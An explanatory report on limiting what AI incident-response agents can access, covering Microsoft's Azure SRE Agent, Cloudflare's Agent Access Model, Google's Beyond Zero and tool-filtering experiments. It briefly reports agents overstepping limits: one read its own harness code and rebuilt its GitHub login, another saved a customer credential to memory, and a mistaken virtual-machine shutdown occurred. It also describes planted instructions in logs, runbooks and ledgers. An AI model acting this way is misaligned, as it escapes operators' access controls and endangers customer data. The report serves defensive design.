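A more controlled comparison supports the same conclusion. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) tested five ways of giving agents tools on two benchmarks of office work. Agents with a shell scored higher than agents without one and were among the cheapest to run. Adding specialised tools to the shell produced no detectable gain. However, the tasks did not involve outages, and the scores don't measure what else the agents could have reached through the shell.

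### Fifty specialists and too many handoffs

After the version with a hundred tools and before the final design, Microsoft tried dividing the work among agents. Each specialist covered one Azure service and loaded only that service's tools. An orchestrator passed a request to a specialist, which could hand it on with the results so far if the investigation led to another service. This arrangement resembles the task templates in the current product, and it worked well while there were few specialists. With more than 50, it stopped working, and the agents almost always failed on problems that took more than four handoffs.

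sanchitmehta describes several reasons. Each specialist knew only the ones it could call directly, so a user with a reasonable question might learn that the agent couldn't help, although a suitable specialist existed three handoffs away. This was over-blocking that nobody had chosen. Now Assist had the opposite fault in Costello's test, where every agent in the channel could find every other. Letting all 50 specialists find one another would have cured Microsoft's problem and brought back ServiceNow's.

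The specialist agents also had too narrow a view. An engineer who mainly works on Kubernetes knows enough about networks to suspect a routing fault, but the agents lacked this overlapping knowledge. Some gave up too early, some chased symptoms in their own service while the cause was elsewhere, and some passed the work back and forth without making progress. Limiting the number of handoffs helped with these loops but complicated the design. One specialist with badly written instructions could also spoil a whole investigation, because its confused output went to the agents that followed.

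The failure beyond four handoffs is steeper than chance failures at each handoff would explain. If each handoff worked 80% of the time, a chain of five would succeed about one time in three. The number of handoffs may partly be a symptom, since lost agents tend to pass work around, and a problem that crosses five services is hard anyway. Microsoft gives no counts, so there isn't enough evidence to treat four as a general limit.

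The industrial network company Westermo had milder problems with agents that analyse failed overnight tests. According to *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026), its multi-agent version was about three times slower than a single agent and twice as costly, with no gain in quality.

Microsoft replaced its specialist agents with a few generalists. It still lets customers build custom agents, which isn't necessarily a mistake, because a company whose response plan sends each incident to one of three custom agents needs few handoffs. But if an incident is attributed to the wrong service, the agent that receives it may investigate only that service.

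### Runbooks, code and notes as files

By early 2026 the generalist agent could investigate and mitigate roughly half of the incidents for many teams inside Microsoft. In March, sanchitmehta (2026) reported in *The Agent that investigates itself* that it did well where engineers had prepared a response plan, a specialist or a set of log queries in advance, and poorly on anything new. The engineers could review only about fifty of some ten thousand investigations a week, so they couldn't solve the problem by preparing more in advance.

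Microsoft put everything the agent might need to read into one workspace as ordinary files: source code, runbooks, descriptions of log tables and notes from past investigations. The agent searches and opens these files with standard commands, as a programmer would. The prompt gives it a starting point, including a list of connected systems and a map of the company's Azure resources.

The agent used this workspace to investigate an alert that Microsoft was saving less than usual by reusing computation on unchanged prompts. For one model, the reusable share had fallen from about 70% to 48% in a week. The agent compared the dates of the drop with the deployment history, opened the code and found a single change that had reordered the prompt. An agent limited to metrics and logs would have seen the drop but not found its cause.

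Source code also helps an agent query logs. Models often invent the names of log tables and columns, and Microsoft's teams had written queries in advance because they didn't trust the agent to write them correctly. An agent with access to the code that writes the logs can look up the names. It can also open the exact version of the code that was running when the fault began. But the agent in this example was reading its own source code, which may also show an agent how its harness logs in. One such agent used this knowledge to rebuild its GitHub login.

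### From 45% to 75% on new incidents

With the file workspace, the agent's investigation addressed the actual root cause in 75% of novel incidents, up from 45%. This is Microsoft's best evidence for open search, and it comes from the team that built the product.

The on-call engineers judged the agent. They know their services well and usually learn eventually what was wrong. But they presumably knew which version of the agent they were judging, and an engineer who has read a persuasive explanation may be quicker to accept it as the cause. sanchitmehta doesn't define "novel" or give the number of incidents. The missing number is probably the smaller problem, because even with only 40 incidents before the change and 40 after, chance alone would rarely produce a rise of 30 points.

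Other changes are a bigger problem for the figure. On the day of that March post, *Azure SRE Agent Now Builds Expertise Like Your Best Engineer* (dchelupati, 2026) announced a package of continuous access to code, memory that lasts between sessions, and background services that learn from past incidents. The team had also begun to trim old material from long investigations and to run separate lines of inquiry in parallel. Over two weeks it eliminated more than 80% of the errors that made investigations stall midway. Any of these changes could have raised the score, depending on when it arrived. Memory also makes it less clear what counts as "novel", because an incident that no playbook covers may still resemble one in the agent's notes.

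More importantly for tool discovery, the comparison didn't test a filter. The agent had already lost its hundred narrow tools before the 45% baseline. After that, it mainly gained more material to read, in a form it could search. An agent that could open only the code, runbooks and notes of the affected service and its dependencies might have achieved most of the same gain. To find out, Microsoft would have to give the same model the same workspace, hide parts of it on some incidents and count how often the agent missed the cause. It would also have to measure how much unrelated material the open version read, which the 75% doesn't reflect.

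Customers can't check the result on their own dashboards either, because the product's "Intent Met" score is different from the measure Microsoft calls by that name. According to Microsoft's *Track Incident Value*, an automated evaluation rates each finished task from one to five, and the score averages incidents together with scheduled jobs such as health checks. It could rise just because the agent ran more easy jobs.

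### Agents with fixed procedures

Microsoft's account lacks a controlled comparison. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran one in *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, though on recorded incidents. They gave every method the same data on 90 cases from eight public datasets and counted how often its first answer named the true cause. Some of the agents choose what to read, while others follow procedures, stages or roles that their designers fixed in advance. The table gives averages for mid-tier models from 2026.

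| Method | How it investigates | Correct first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | The model writes its own commands and code | 77.2% |
| SQL agent | The model writes its own database queries | 72.8% |
| One call | Fixed rules select the evidence; the model answers at once, without tools | 65.3% |
| FoA, the best agent with a fixed design | The program picks a procedure, and the model works within it | 53.3% |
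| NSigma, the best method without a language model | A formula ranks unusual metrics | 38.9% |

In one case, an online shop's inventory service had stopped receiving calls. It logged no errors, but the shopping cart's logs contained hundreds of refused connections to it. Codex and the SQL agent both found those lines. FoA's program matched the incident to a general procedure with no step for reading logs, so FoA did not read them and identified the cart as the cause. A discovery filter that withheld the logs would have had the same effect.

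The match was poor partly because of the test. FoA is designed for alerts that include the type of fault, but Bi and colleagues withheld the fault type from every method because it would have revealed the answer. Real alerts often contain more information. In the 17 cases with the most kinds of data, FoA did as well as Codex.

The results are also less favourable to open access than the title suggests. The one-call method couldn't look anything up, yet on average it beat every agent with a fixed design. Freedom to reason about the evidence apparently mattered more than freedom to search for it. Codex could read only the folder for that case and could not use the network or change the data, so its score is evidence for free search inside a small workspace, which a company could set up for each incident. Bi and colleagues say they haven't shown that the fixed procedures cause the lower accuracy,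 and they suggest removing the fixed steps from one agent and testing it again.

Written procedures can still help an agent that has the right one. *StepFly* (2025) reports that a system for working through troubleshooting guides had a success rate of about 94% with GPT-4.1 and 84% with a smaller model. Those rates are for incidents that already had a guide, whereas Microsoft's 75% is for new ones. An incident agent needs to be able to follow a runbook and to abandon it when the evidence doesn't fit, and fixed designs like FoA's make abandoning it difficult.

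### What to limit when the agent has a shell

A discovery filter restricts an agent less when the tools are broad. A single tool that runs any Azure command, as with DeploymentAnalyzer, can do nearly everything a hundred narrower tools could, and more. The model already knows the commands, so shortening the tool list doesn't hide them. Counting surplus tools is therefore a crude measure of safety, because it makes an agent with five tools look far safer than one with a hundred even if one of the five can run any command.

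According to sanchitmehta, Microsoft's agent can also install software packages, and sometimes adds a specialised command-line program to its tools during an investigation. A list of tools written beforehand can't include programs added this way.

Hiding a tool still works when the agent has no other way to do the task, for instance when the shop keeps the refund key where the shell can't access it. Otherwise the limit has to apply to commands, credentials or the systems the agent can connect to.

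Checking commands is the most flexible option and the easiest to get wrong. Microsoft has separate tools for reading and writing with az and kubectl, so a company can give an agent one without the other. A user can also approve a single command, such as applying the settings in a file called deploy.yaml. But that approval covers the file's name and not its contents, so an agent that can edit the file can change what the command does. A ban on deletion can also miss commands that don't contain the word "delete", such as one that takes a service offline by reducing it to zero copies.

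A credential's limits apply however the agent phrases its request. If the agent's identity has read-only access, Azure refuses every change, even one requested by a newly installed program. The drawback is again the shared identity, which usually permits more than the current task needs.

Network limits block actions that the other limits miss, such as sending data to an outside service. In mid-2026, Microsoft still left network access unrestricted by default, although it recommended this setting only for short-lived test environments without sensitive data. The rebuilt runtime restricts it by default, so customers have to find out which default applies to them.

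Microsoft credits the August account of that runtime to Sanchit Mehta, evidently the same engineer who had argued for broad tools in December. The two positions are compatible because a company can let an agent run any command if the credentials and the network make the dangerous ones fail. The invented shop could give its agent a shell with a read-only identity for investigating, plus a separate rollback tool whose credential stays outside the shell. The agent could then follow unexpected leads without being able to change anything as it investigates.

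### Reasons to withhold a runbook

Companies have some good reasons not to let agents read every runbook, even though a runbook can't change a live system by itself.

- Some runbooks contain passwords or keys that an engineer once pasted in for convenience. Once the agent opens the file, the secret is in its prompt and may spread, as one did when Microsoft's agent saved a customer's credential to memory.
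- Emergency procedures explain how to bypass the usual safeguards. An agent in a hurry to finish may treat a last resort as a shortcut.
- Old runbooks describe systems that have since changed. Microsoft's *Memory & Knowledge* warns that outdated documents cause incorrect responses and advises a review every quarter.
- Anyone who can edit the company wiki can plant instructions in a runbook. This is worse than planting them in a log, because the harness tells the agent to follow runbooks.

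Secrets belong in a credential store whether or not agents can read the file, so hiding a document that contains one is rarely the best fix. For old runbooks, a date and a named owner would probably help more than a filter. The case for limiting what agents can find is stronger for emergency procedures and files that many people can edit.

The harm from hiding a needed runbook is hard to see. When a system refuses a call, the agent gets an error it can report, but when a search leaves out a document, the agent just gets a shorter list of results and carries on with its general knowledge. It may then do what the missing runbook warned against. For example, a filter that hides the database runbook to keep an agent from starting a failover also hides the warning not to restart the database during a backup.

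It is also hard to predict which runbook an incident will need. In msandbu's case of the expired certificate, a filter based on the affected service would have offered the runbook for the containers, which were healthy. In a customer story from AWS, an agent at Western Governors University resolved a disruption in 28 minutes, against an estimated two hours, after finding information that existed only in internal documents nobody had found before, and so nobody would have put on an approved list. The story is marketing material and the estimate covers one incident, but forgotten documents are common enough.

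More documentation doesn't guarantee faster repairs. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025) describes an agent at Amazon that could read a team's runbooks and design documents and was told to consult the runbooks first. It handled 232 tickets over 17 weeks. In the first eight weeks, the documentation grew by about 23%, from roughly 61,000 words to 76,000. In the remaining nine weeks, the agent also compared its initial assessment of each ticket with the eventual fix and suggested edits to the runbooks.

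D'Antonio and Xie saw resolution times fall during part of the first phase, and the engineers liked the system, but the weekly figures don't show a lasting improvement. Tickets from automatic alarms stayed open for about 4.2 days on average in the first phase and 4.7 in the second. A few long tickets can shift these averages a lot, there was no comparison group, and a ticket may stay open long after the harm has stopped. The study therefore can't show whether better runbooks shorten outages. It does support the more modest claim that a team's runbooks always have gaps and an agent can't rely on them alone.

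### Three ways to limit documents

A company can leave files out of the agent's workspace, let the agent load instructions when it needs them, or run searches that enforce permissions. The table compares how these methods work when used as intended.

| Method | What decides access | What the agent knows about a document it hasn't opened | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files left out of the workspace | Whoever sets up the workspace | Nothing | Nobody notices that a needed file is missing |
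| Skills loaded on demand | A list of permitted skills, then the model's own choice | Its name and description | A poor description leads the agent to skip it |
| Search that respects permissions | The user's access rights, plus any hidden sites | Nothing, unless a search returns it | Rights that are too broad, and slow updates |

Leaving a file out of the agent's sandbox is the firmest way to limit access to it. In the March account, the sandbox determines both what the agent can act on and what information it can get, which sanchitmehta regards as an advantage. The limit works only if the agent cannot get the file another way, such as through a GitHub login that can download the whole repository. Somebody also has to choose the files before anyone knows the cause of the problem, which requires the guessing that open search was supposed to avoid.

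Skills are a compromise in which the agent first sees only a short description of each procedure and opens the full text if it seems relevant. The agent can therefore tell that a database procedure exists without reading it, and could ask for access if it isn't allowed to read it. According to Microsoft's *Skills*, Azure SRE Agent can use the tools that come with a skill only while that skill is active. At most five skills can be active at once, and loading a sixth removes the oldest.

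The model decides when to load a skill, so although the tools come and go with the work, as they would under least privilege, the agent can be misled into loading ones it doesn't need. Text planted in a log could make an incident look like a database fault, and the agent would then load the database skill along with its tools. The real limit on access is the list of skills that an administrator permits for each custom agent. In long incidents, the harness also clears the active skills when it summarises the conversation to save space, and the agent then has to notice that it needs to read the procedure again.

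AWS's *DevOps Agent Skills* explains that a company can limit a skill to the agent that first assesses an incident, the one that looks for the cause or the one that handles mitigation. A failover procedure, for example, could stay hidden until the investigation ends. AWS presents this mainly as a way to save space in the prompt and keep agents focused. By default, a new skill goes to every type of agent. AWS has also automatically converted customers' runbooks into skills. A vague description can make the agent ignore a good procedure, so customers should check the descriptions of these converted skills. If an engineer switches off a faulty skill during an outage, investigations already under way keep using it.

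The third method comes from office software. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from documents they have permission to open, many of them in SharePoint, Microsoft's document storage system. Permissions in large companies are often far too broad. Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content* describes a setting, Restricted Content Discovery, that keeps a chosen site out of Copilot's answers and company-wide search. The setting doesn't change permissions, so an employee who has the link can still open a file, and Copilot can still summarise an open document. Microsoft intends the setting to give administrators time to correct the permissions.

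The setting originally exempted files that the user owned or had recently used, so people could still find what they were working on when a site was hidden. In July, Microsoft (2026) announced that recently used files on restricted sites would also disappear from Copilot and search, and in August it revised the timetable. Hiding those files makes the filter stricter and raises the risk of over-blocking. Microsoft already warns that overusing the setting leads to inaccurate or incomplete answers, but it gives no measurements.

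Microsoft's *Restricted SharePoint Search* limits company-wide search and Copilot to a list of approved sites. This is safer when nobody knows which sites are badly protected, but it hides every useful site that the administrators forget to add.

Neither setting depends on the task. For a site with more than 500,000 items, a change to Restricted Content Discovery can take over a week to reach search and Copilot, which is too slow to reveal a runbook for one outage and then hide it again. An incident agent would need a search that checks permissions on each query and bases access partly on the current incident.

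For the invented shop, a mix of narrow and open access seems best. The support agent's workspace could contain only the returns and refunds runbooks, because a ticket makes the subject fairly clear. The incident agent could see the titles of all operational runbooks and open most of them without approval. An engineer would have to release the text of emergency procedures, but their titles would be visible, so the agent would at least know what to ask for.

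### Notes that outlast the incident

An agent's own notes can undo these limits. Azure SRE Agent reviews each conversation once it has been inactive for 30 minutes and records the symptoms, the cause and what worked. If an incident agent reads a restricted procedure and writes the main steps into its notes, a later conversation may find the notes even though the procedure is still hidden. In late 2025, Microsoft said every user of the agent could access saved memories in any conversation. The rebuilt system restricts memory by role, but this doesn't separate tickets from outages. The notes would need to inherit the restrictions on the documents they came from.

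Notes also go out of date, and sanchitmehta calls this problem unsolved. When two sessions record conflicting advice, the model has to reconcile it, and the team relies on dates and on marking old advice as obsolete. The team first searched its notes by similarity of meaning, but two descriptions of the same fault can look unrelated, so it now keeps plain text files that the agent browses from an index.

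Microsoft's documentation includes an example of a note that a restart with no grace period fixed a stuck deployment. Such a restart gives a program no time to shut down properly, which may be fine for a web server that stores nothing but harmful for a database. The agent prioritizes past sessions on the same resource, which makes it less likely to apply the note to the wrong service but doesn't help if the service has changed since. The mistaken virtual machine shutdown was also based on a memory of this kind.

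The agent loads one summary file of about 2,000 characters at the start of every conversation, so a mistake there affects both support questions and outages. Users can also ask the agent to turn a finished investigation into a troubleshooting guide. According to dchelupati, who mentions no review step, the agent writes the guide, uploads it and follows it the next time a similar problem occurs. If an attacker planted text in a log, it could end up in the guide through the investigation, and the agent would later treat it as the company's own procedure.

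The Amazon team kept a person in that step. Its agent only suggested edits to the runbook, and the on-call engineers decided which to make. But D'Antonio and Xie note that updating documentation had lower priority than active incidents. A company that relies on such reviews has to set aside time for them, or the agent will keep following the old runbook while its corrections wait for review.

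## Access fixed when the task starts: Cloudflare's Agent Access Model

Cloudflare, whose network sits between websites and their visitors, published a design in August 2026 in which a company decides what an agent may do when a task starts, before anyone knows what is wrong. After that, the agent's access can only shrink. In *The Agent Access Model*, Silverlock calls the design a reference architecture. Surapani and colleagues would judge a least-privilege design by the attacks it prevents, its false denials, its burden on users and the delay it adds, but Silverlock reports no measured results. Cloudflare also sells the kind of network and computing platform that the design needs.

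### From a template to a ceiling

The design starts with a task template, which somebody writes and approves once for each kind of task rather than each time the task runs. Silverlock's example is a reconciliation task that is allowed to read three tables and post to one channel.

When a task starts, a program called the Access Engine reduces the template to the permissions that are also held by whoever started the task and by the agent service. It then applies any rules set by the owners of the data. The result is the task's ceiling:

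ceiling = template ∩ starter's rights ∩ agent service's rights ∩ owners' rules

The symbol ∩ means that a permission must appear in every set. If the ticket template allows refunds but the support worker who starts the task can't issue them, the agent can't issue them either. This prevents a junior employee from using a powerful shared agent to do things they aren't permitted to do, a risk Microsoft had warned about. Cloudflare applies the same principle to its staff, who should never gain permissions by using AI.

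The intersection restricts access less when an alert starts the task. The alerting system needs enough authority for every repair it might trigger, so nearly all the restrictions come from the template.

Next, an identity broker issues a credential that names the agent, the person it acts for and the task. The credential expires no later than the task does. If stolen, it is useless without a separate proof key, which the harness holds. The proof made with this key covers a request's address and method but not its contents, so the harness has to freeze the whole request, get it authorised and then send exactly that version. Otherwise an agent could get permission for a small refund and request a large one.

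The harness and the network both enforce the ceiling. The harness refuses any tool call that the task's policy doesn't name. The network blocks connections to any destination the policy doesn't name, including those attempted by programs the agent launched. A bug or configuration mistake in one therefore shouldn't remove the limits enforced by the other. But both get the policy from the same control system, and if it fails they have to refuse everything. That is reasonable for a support ticket, but during an outage it could lock out the agent that is supposed to help fix it.

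### Access that only shrinks

During the task, a mechanism called the Trust Ratchet removes permissions when certain events occur, such as the agent reading protected data. The template's policy lists these events and the permissions each one removes. The harness withholds the protected data from the agent until every enforcement point has confirmed the new limits. Nobody can restore the lost permissions to a running task.

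In Silverlock's example, a nightly agent collects a settlement report from a payment processor, compares it with two ledgers and posts a summary for the finance team. Its ceiling, which lasts ten minutes, also allows it to open a support case with a vendor. The report counts as protected, so the ratchet closes the paths to the processor and to vendor support before the model sees the report. One of the ledgers contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries to do this, but the harness blocks it. The agent can't send the history out in the summary either, because the summary has room only for a status and some totals.

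This breaks up Willison's "lethal trifecta" by removing the agent's ability to send data out just before it reads private data. It also hinders legitimate work. The support operation exists to handle exceptions, but the agent would find most of them by comparing the report with the ledgers, and by then it can't contact support. Silverlock acknowledges that a broad ratchet also blocks harmless actions, and would use those refusals to improve the next version of the template.

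### Two templates for the invented shop

These templates are illustrations, and the times and amounts in them are invented. They draw on the shop's twelve tools.

| | Support ticket | Checkout outage |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Read ticket, search orders, read runbook, draft reply, issue refund | Read logs, read metrics, read runbook, restart one replica, scale service, roll back release |
| Data | This ticket and this customer's orders | Logs and metrics from the checkout, the payment service and the database |
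| Documents | Returns and refunds runbooks | Titles of all operational runbooks, and the text of all except emergency procedures |
| Duration | 15 minutes | 2 hours |
| Approvals | Refunds above $50 | Every rollback |
| Limit after reading protected data | Replies go only to this customer | Findings go only to the incident channel |

The ticket template should rarely block anything useful. If the ticket turns out to involve a second order, the support worker can start another task without much harm.

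The outage template is harder to get right. It leaves out the tools for writing to the database and failing it over, since many checkout faults need neither. The task's maximum lifetime is also a guess, and renewing the credential can't extend it. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the company's network failure on 18 November 2025 lasted about two hours and ten minutes, so a two-hour task would have expired shortly before it ended.

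The ratchet also gives less protection during the outage than on the ticket. An incident agent has to read logs before it repairs anything, so the shop can't remove the repair tools as soon as the agent has read one. Only the engineer's approval would stop a needless rollback prompted by planted text.

### When the checkout fault is in the database

Suppose an alarm starts the outage agent at 14:00. It restarts a replica, which doesn't help, and at 14:09 it finds that the database has stopped accepting writes. The shop needs a failover, but the failover tool is above the task's ceiling. Under Cloudflare's design, somebody has to authorise a new task from a database template, and that task starts in a fresh, isolated environment.

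Some of the resulting delay would occur under any design, because the shop wants an engineer to approve every failover and somebody has to look at the evidence first. This design adds the time needed to start a second agent, plus any time that agent spends rediscovering what the first one found.

A short handover could record when the writes stopped, that the restart failed, and where to find the evidence, which is most of what the first agent learned. But any protected data that enters the new task must have a classification at least as strict as its source's. If the notes quote customer details from the logs, the second agent starts with restricted access, unless an authorised step lowers the classification first. A database template would have to allow a failover in that restricted state, or the new task would be useless.

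Starting fresh improves security because a handover limited to a few fixed fields excludes most planted text, whereas Microsoft's custom agents pass on the full conversation. The second agent may still find the planted text in the same logs. The shop should stop the first task before the failover, or the first agent could still propose a rollback while the database is switching over.

The shop could avoid the second task by putting the failover in the checkout template and holding it for approval. Silverlock lets a person release a high-risk action for a named resource and a limited time, provided the action is already within the ceiling. But then the agent would be given the failover tool in every checkout incident. If access can never grow during a task, template writers have a reason to include anything an incident might conceivably need, and the template would then offer little protection.

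Faults do spread this way. In November 2025, a failure in Cloudflare's bot detection also took down a check on its dashboard's login page, so some customers couldn't log in to change their settings. Cloudflare says that in both that outage and another in December, its security systems kept staff from tools they needed, which slowed the repairs. It doesn't say by how much, and the people affected were engineers, not agents.

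In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) trace the difficulty to agents often receiving authority before their plans are complete. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) measured a related problem on 100 synthetic office tasks. Noyan fixed each task's permissions in advance, granting only those that the department allowed and a model predicted the task would need. This reduced exposure by 84.4% compared with granting all 15 permissions every time, with high-risk permissions counting three times as much as low-risk ones. But 23 of the tasks lacked at least one permission they needed.

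Noyan's experiment doesn't test Cloudflare's design, since a careful person might write templates that are better than a model's predictions. On the other hand, each task in the experiment came with a written description of the work, while an outage starts with little more than an alarm.

### Widening access during a task

Other designs let an agent gain more access while it runs. Azure SRE Agent can borrow an administrator's permissions, and the July revision of MCP also lets a client ask for more rights partway through a task. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, a client that does so should keep the scopes it requested earlier. In Cloudflare's design, such a request can succeed only within the limit set when the task started. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that an agent's access adjust as its task evolves and that any increase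 require explicit authorisation, which is compatible with both approaches.

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, propose that an agent start with little access and lease more, within outer limits set by its owner. Leases use up a budget that refills over time, and the agent sees the price before it chooses an action:

cost per minute = *s* × Σ(*h* × *w*)

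The sum covers every extra permission the agent holds. The weight *w* is higher for more powerful permissions: for instance, 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor *h* rises if the agent keeps asking, and *s* rises as the session gets closer to a forbidden combination of permissions. In the example, a lease lasts at most 60/*w* minutes, so the agent can hold an extra write permission for up to 20 minutes.

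Parkinson and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated coding task. The agent spends 93 units if it reads the code first, asks for write access once it has a diagnosis, and gives up both permissions when it finishes. Leasing both for 20 minutes at the start would cost 240 units. They chose the numbers to show how the model behaves, and nobody has yet tested whether agents would respond to such prices.

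With leases, the shop's agent could in principle gain the failover tool and keep everything it had learned. However, the proposal forbids one session from combining untrusted text, sensitive data and a way to change things or send data out. Anything the agent has read counts until the session ends. Logs often contain text that customers typed, and sometimes their personal details, so an agent that had read both could not lease the failover tool without a special exception. The same would apply to a new session that read the same logs. To use this design, the shop would first have to remove personal data from its logs.

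Parkinson and colleagues also want access to be either banned or approved for each use where misuse can't be undone, which probably includes a failover. Elevation would therefore let the agent keep the context it would lose by starting a new task, but it would still have to wait for an engineer.

*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) takes a middle position, in which access can shrink freely and can grow when there is evidence for it, but never beyond a ceiling *B* that the user fixed at the start. Active access at time *t* is *P*ₜ = *P*ₜᵖʳᵒᵖ ∩ *B*, where *P*ₜᵖʳᵒᵖ is the access proposed at that time. The paper adds that evidence the agent can produce itself doesn't make the system safer against an attacker, because a misled agent can produce it too.

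The shop could apply this idea by including the failover in the checkout ceiling but keeping it inactive until the database's own monitor reports failed writes. Neither the agent nor someone who plants text in a log can write to that monitor. An engineer would still have to approve the failover, but most checkout incidents would never activate the tool. This seems to suit outages better than access that only shrinks. Cloudflare's stricter rule suits tickets, where the agent rarely needs anything new once it has read the customer's data.

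### Permissions that nobody uses

Templates tend to collect permissions that their tasks never use. Parkinson and colleagues cite a Microsoft analysis of several cloud platforms in which accounts used only 1% of the permissions they held. Cloudflare's design includes a Grant Review Loop, which compares each template with task logs. If a permission has gone unused through many successful runs, the loop proposes removing it. If the same refusal repeatedly coincides with failed work, and the task's definition and the resource owner support wider access, the loop proposes adding the permission. A person decides whether to accept each proposal, and any change applies only to future tasks.

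Silverlock warns that repeated refusals prove little by themselves, since an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine. An unused permission may be needed for a rare recovery. Suppose the shop has put failover in its checkout template and one checkout incident in 50 needs it. The chance that 30 incidents in a row don't need it is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. After 30 clean runs, the review would more likely than not find this high-risk permission unused and propose removing it. If it were removed, the agent couldn't fail over the next time the database failed.

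The reviewer therefore needs to know what a permission is for as well as how often agents use it. The shop could mark the failover as a recovery permission and test it in regular drills, which would also add uses to the log. Cloudflare did something similar for its engineers after the 2025 outages, building backup authorisation paths for 18 key services and holding a drill in April 2026 with more than 200 staff. Unlike a count of past uses, a drill can also show that a path no longer works.

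Leases are another option. A permission dropped from an agent's starting access could stay within the owner's outer limits, so the agent could still request it.

### One agent for several people

All of this assumes that each task runs under the authority of one person or system. In Silverlock's example of a shared agent, Alice is allowed to see revenue data but Bob is not. The agent summarises a discussion using a source that only Alice can open, and then Bob asks it a question. If the agent draws on the summary, it may leak the data. If it uses only what both are allowed to see, it becomes less useful to Alice. A saved answer prepared for Alice may also later go to Bob.

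An agent limited to the permissions that a support worker and an engineer share could do almost nothing for them in the incident channel if they had only the access in the two templates. The only tool they would share is the runbook reader, and it opens different runbooks for each of them. The shop could instead run a separate agent for each person, but then the engineer's agent wouldn't have information about the complaints that support is receiving.

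Silverlock suggests labeling every piece of data with its source and the authority under which the agent obtained it, then checking those labels before the data enters the prompt and again before an answer goes out. The labels have to survive when the model combines several sources in one sentence, and something other than the model has to track them. Silverlock doesn't claim to solve the problem and knows of no widely deployed system that does all this.

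Cloudflare's design therefore covers an incident agent that works under the on-call engineer's authority, but not the channel where the agent posts. Support staff and managers often join that channel during an outage and can read what the agent writes.

### Judging each action: Google's Beyond Zero

Google's approach relies less on a boundary drawn at the start. *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, May 2026) describes a system that decides on each action by people and agents as it happens, so their access grows and shrinks with the work. Fixed rules set a minimum level of protection. On top of them, an AI reasoning engine assesses who is asking, what work that person has been assigned, how sensitive the data is and what else has happened recently. It can allow the action, deny it or issue a challenge, such as asking for a reason or a manager's approval.

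In one example, an agent called SalesGenie is allowed to read sales reports but tries to open a strategic planning document. Google's older system would allow this because the user and the agent both have valid identities. The new system finds that the user works only on financial services accounts in the Northeast. The user has to confirm the request and then get approval from the team that owns the document. If the user fails these challenges and a slower investigation finds further signs of misuse, the system cuts off access.

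Access in this example depends on a fixed rule that data of that classification requires a matching work assignment. AI helps to classify the document and work out the assignment in advance, but the example gives little evidence of how well the engine judges cases that no rule covers.

The shop's database failure is such a case. A reasoning engine could notice the failed writes and let the existing agent fail over the database, perhaps after an engineer's approval, with no new task or handover. But the engine also reads the agent's prompts and plans, which planted text can influence. Silverlock objects to inferred intent in general for this reason, and prefers to limit what an agent can do so that there is less to judge. The two designs can work together, with the engine deciding only on actions within the task's ceiling.

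An engine that looks for unusual behaviour may also flag legitimate work during an outage. One of Valente and Zalewski's warning signs is an administrator who looks up basic questions about a system and then attempts several high-risk operations in quick succession. An engineer called out at night to fix an unfamiliar service with an agent's help might look much the same. The challenge in that example is to touch a security key, which an engineer can do quickly but an agent working alone cannot do.

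Google has published no measurements of this system either. *Going Beyond Zero* (Adkins and Ramamoorthy, 2026) reports that early internal prototypes and deployments improved the detection of access abuse, but gives no figures. InfoQ's *Beyond Zero* (2026) quotes Kane Narraway, a security manager at Canva, who calls the paper "aspirational" and notes that Google hasn't built all the components. Other practitioners in the article object to access decisions that are hard to predict, test or audit. An engineer can check before an outage whether a task template includes the failover tool, but can't be sure in advance what a reasoning engine will decide.

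## Hiding risky tools until they are authorised: the RACG experiment

A task template lists its tools once, so the invented shop's outage agent has the rollback tool from the first alarm, although an engineer must approve each use. A filter could instead rebuild the list at every step and leave out a risky tool until the agent needs it and somebody has authorised it. Two independent researchers, Laxmipriya Ganesh Iyer and Rahul Suresh Babu, built and tested such a filter in 2026. They also measured how often it withheld a tool the task needed, which Google and Cloudflare have not reported for their designs.

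### The next tool on the shortest path

Babu and Iyer (2026) began with a filter that ignores risk, which they call Causal Minimal Tool Filtering (CMTF) in *ToolChoiceConfusion*. For each tool, someone writes down which facts it requires and which it produces. The filter keeps a list of known facts, searches for the shortest chain of tools that leads from them to the goal, and shows the agent only the first tool in that chain. After each call, it adds the new facts and searches again.

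Their example is a request to move tomorrow's dentist appointment to 4 pm. The tool that updates an event needs the event's identifier, which isn't in the request but can be found by searching the calendar. The agent therefore sees only the search tool at first, and then only the update tool. It never sees the tools for creating or deleting events, although they are also calendar tools.

Babu and Iyer compared six ways of choosing which tools from a catalogue of 100 a model could see. They tested them on 102 invented tasks involving calendars, email and files. Four models attempted every task with every method, for a total of 2,448 runs.

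| Tools the agent sees | Tools per step | Tasks completed | Wrong tools per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 83% | 1.25 | 24,569 |
| Five best keyword matches | 5 | 61% | 2.36 | 4,407 |
| Ten best keyword matches | 10 | 72% | 1.93 | 5,039 |
| Every tool whose requirements are met | 5.73 | 65% | 1.98 | 4,354 |
| The whole shortest path | 1.90 | 99% | 0.03 | 2,555 |
| The next tool only (CMTF) | 1 | 99% | 0.01 | 2,405 |

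Both keyword filters did worse than showing every tool, so a short list didn't help by itself. The gain from CMTF depended on the model. Claude 3.5 Haiku's task success rose from 48% to 94%, but Claude Sonnet 4 and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite completed every task even with all 100 tools visible. Current models would probably gain little in task success from CMTF.

The scoring favours the filter too. Each task has one correct chain, and a run fails if the agent picks a tool for which the simulation has no prepared output. A model that sees 100 tools can therefore fail by choosing a sensible alternative, which isn't possible when it sees only one tool.

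The token savings may not carry over to long incidents either. The benchmark gave the model the current facts at each step, so the model didn't need the whole conversation. An incident agent accumulates a long conversation, and changing its tool list at every step would repeatedly lose the provider's discount for an unchanged prompt.

### Risk labels and required authorisations

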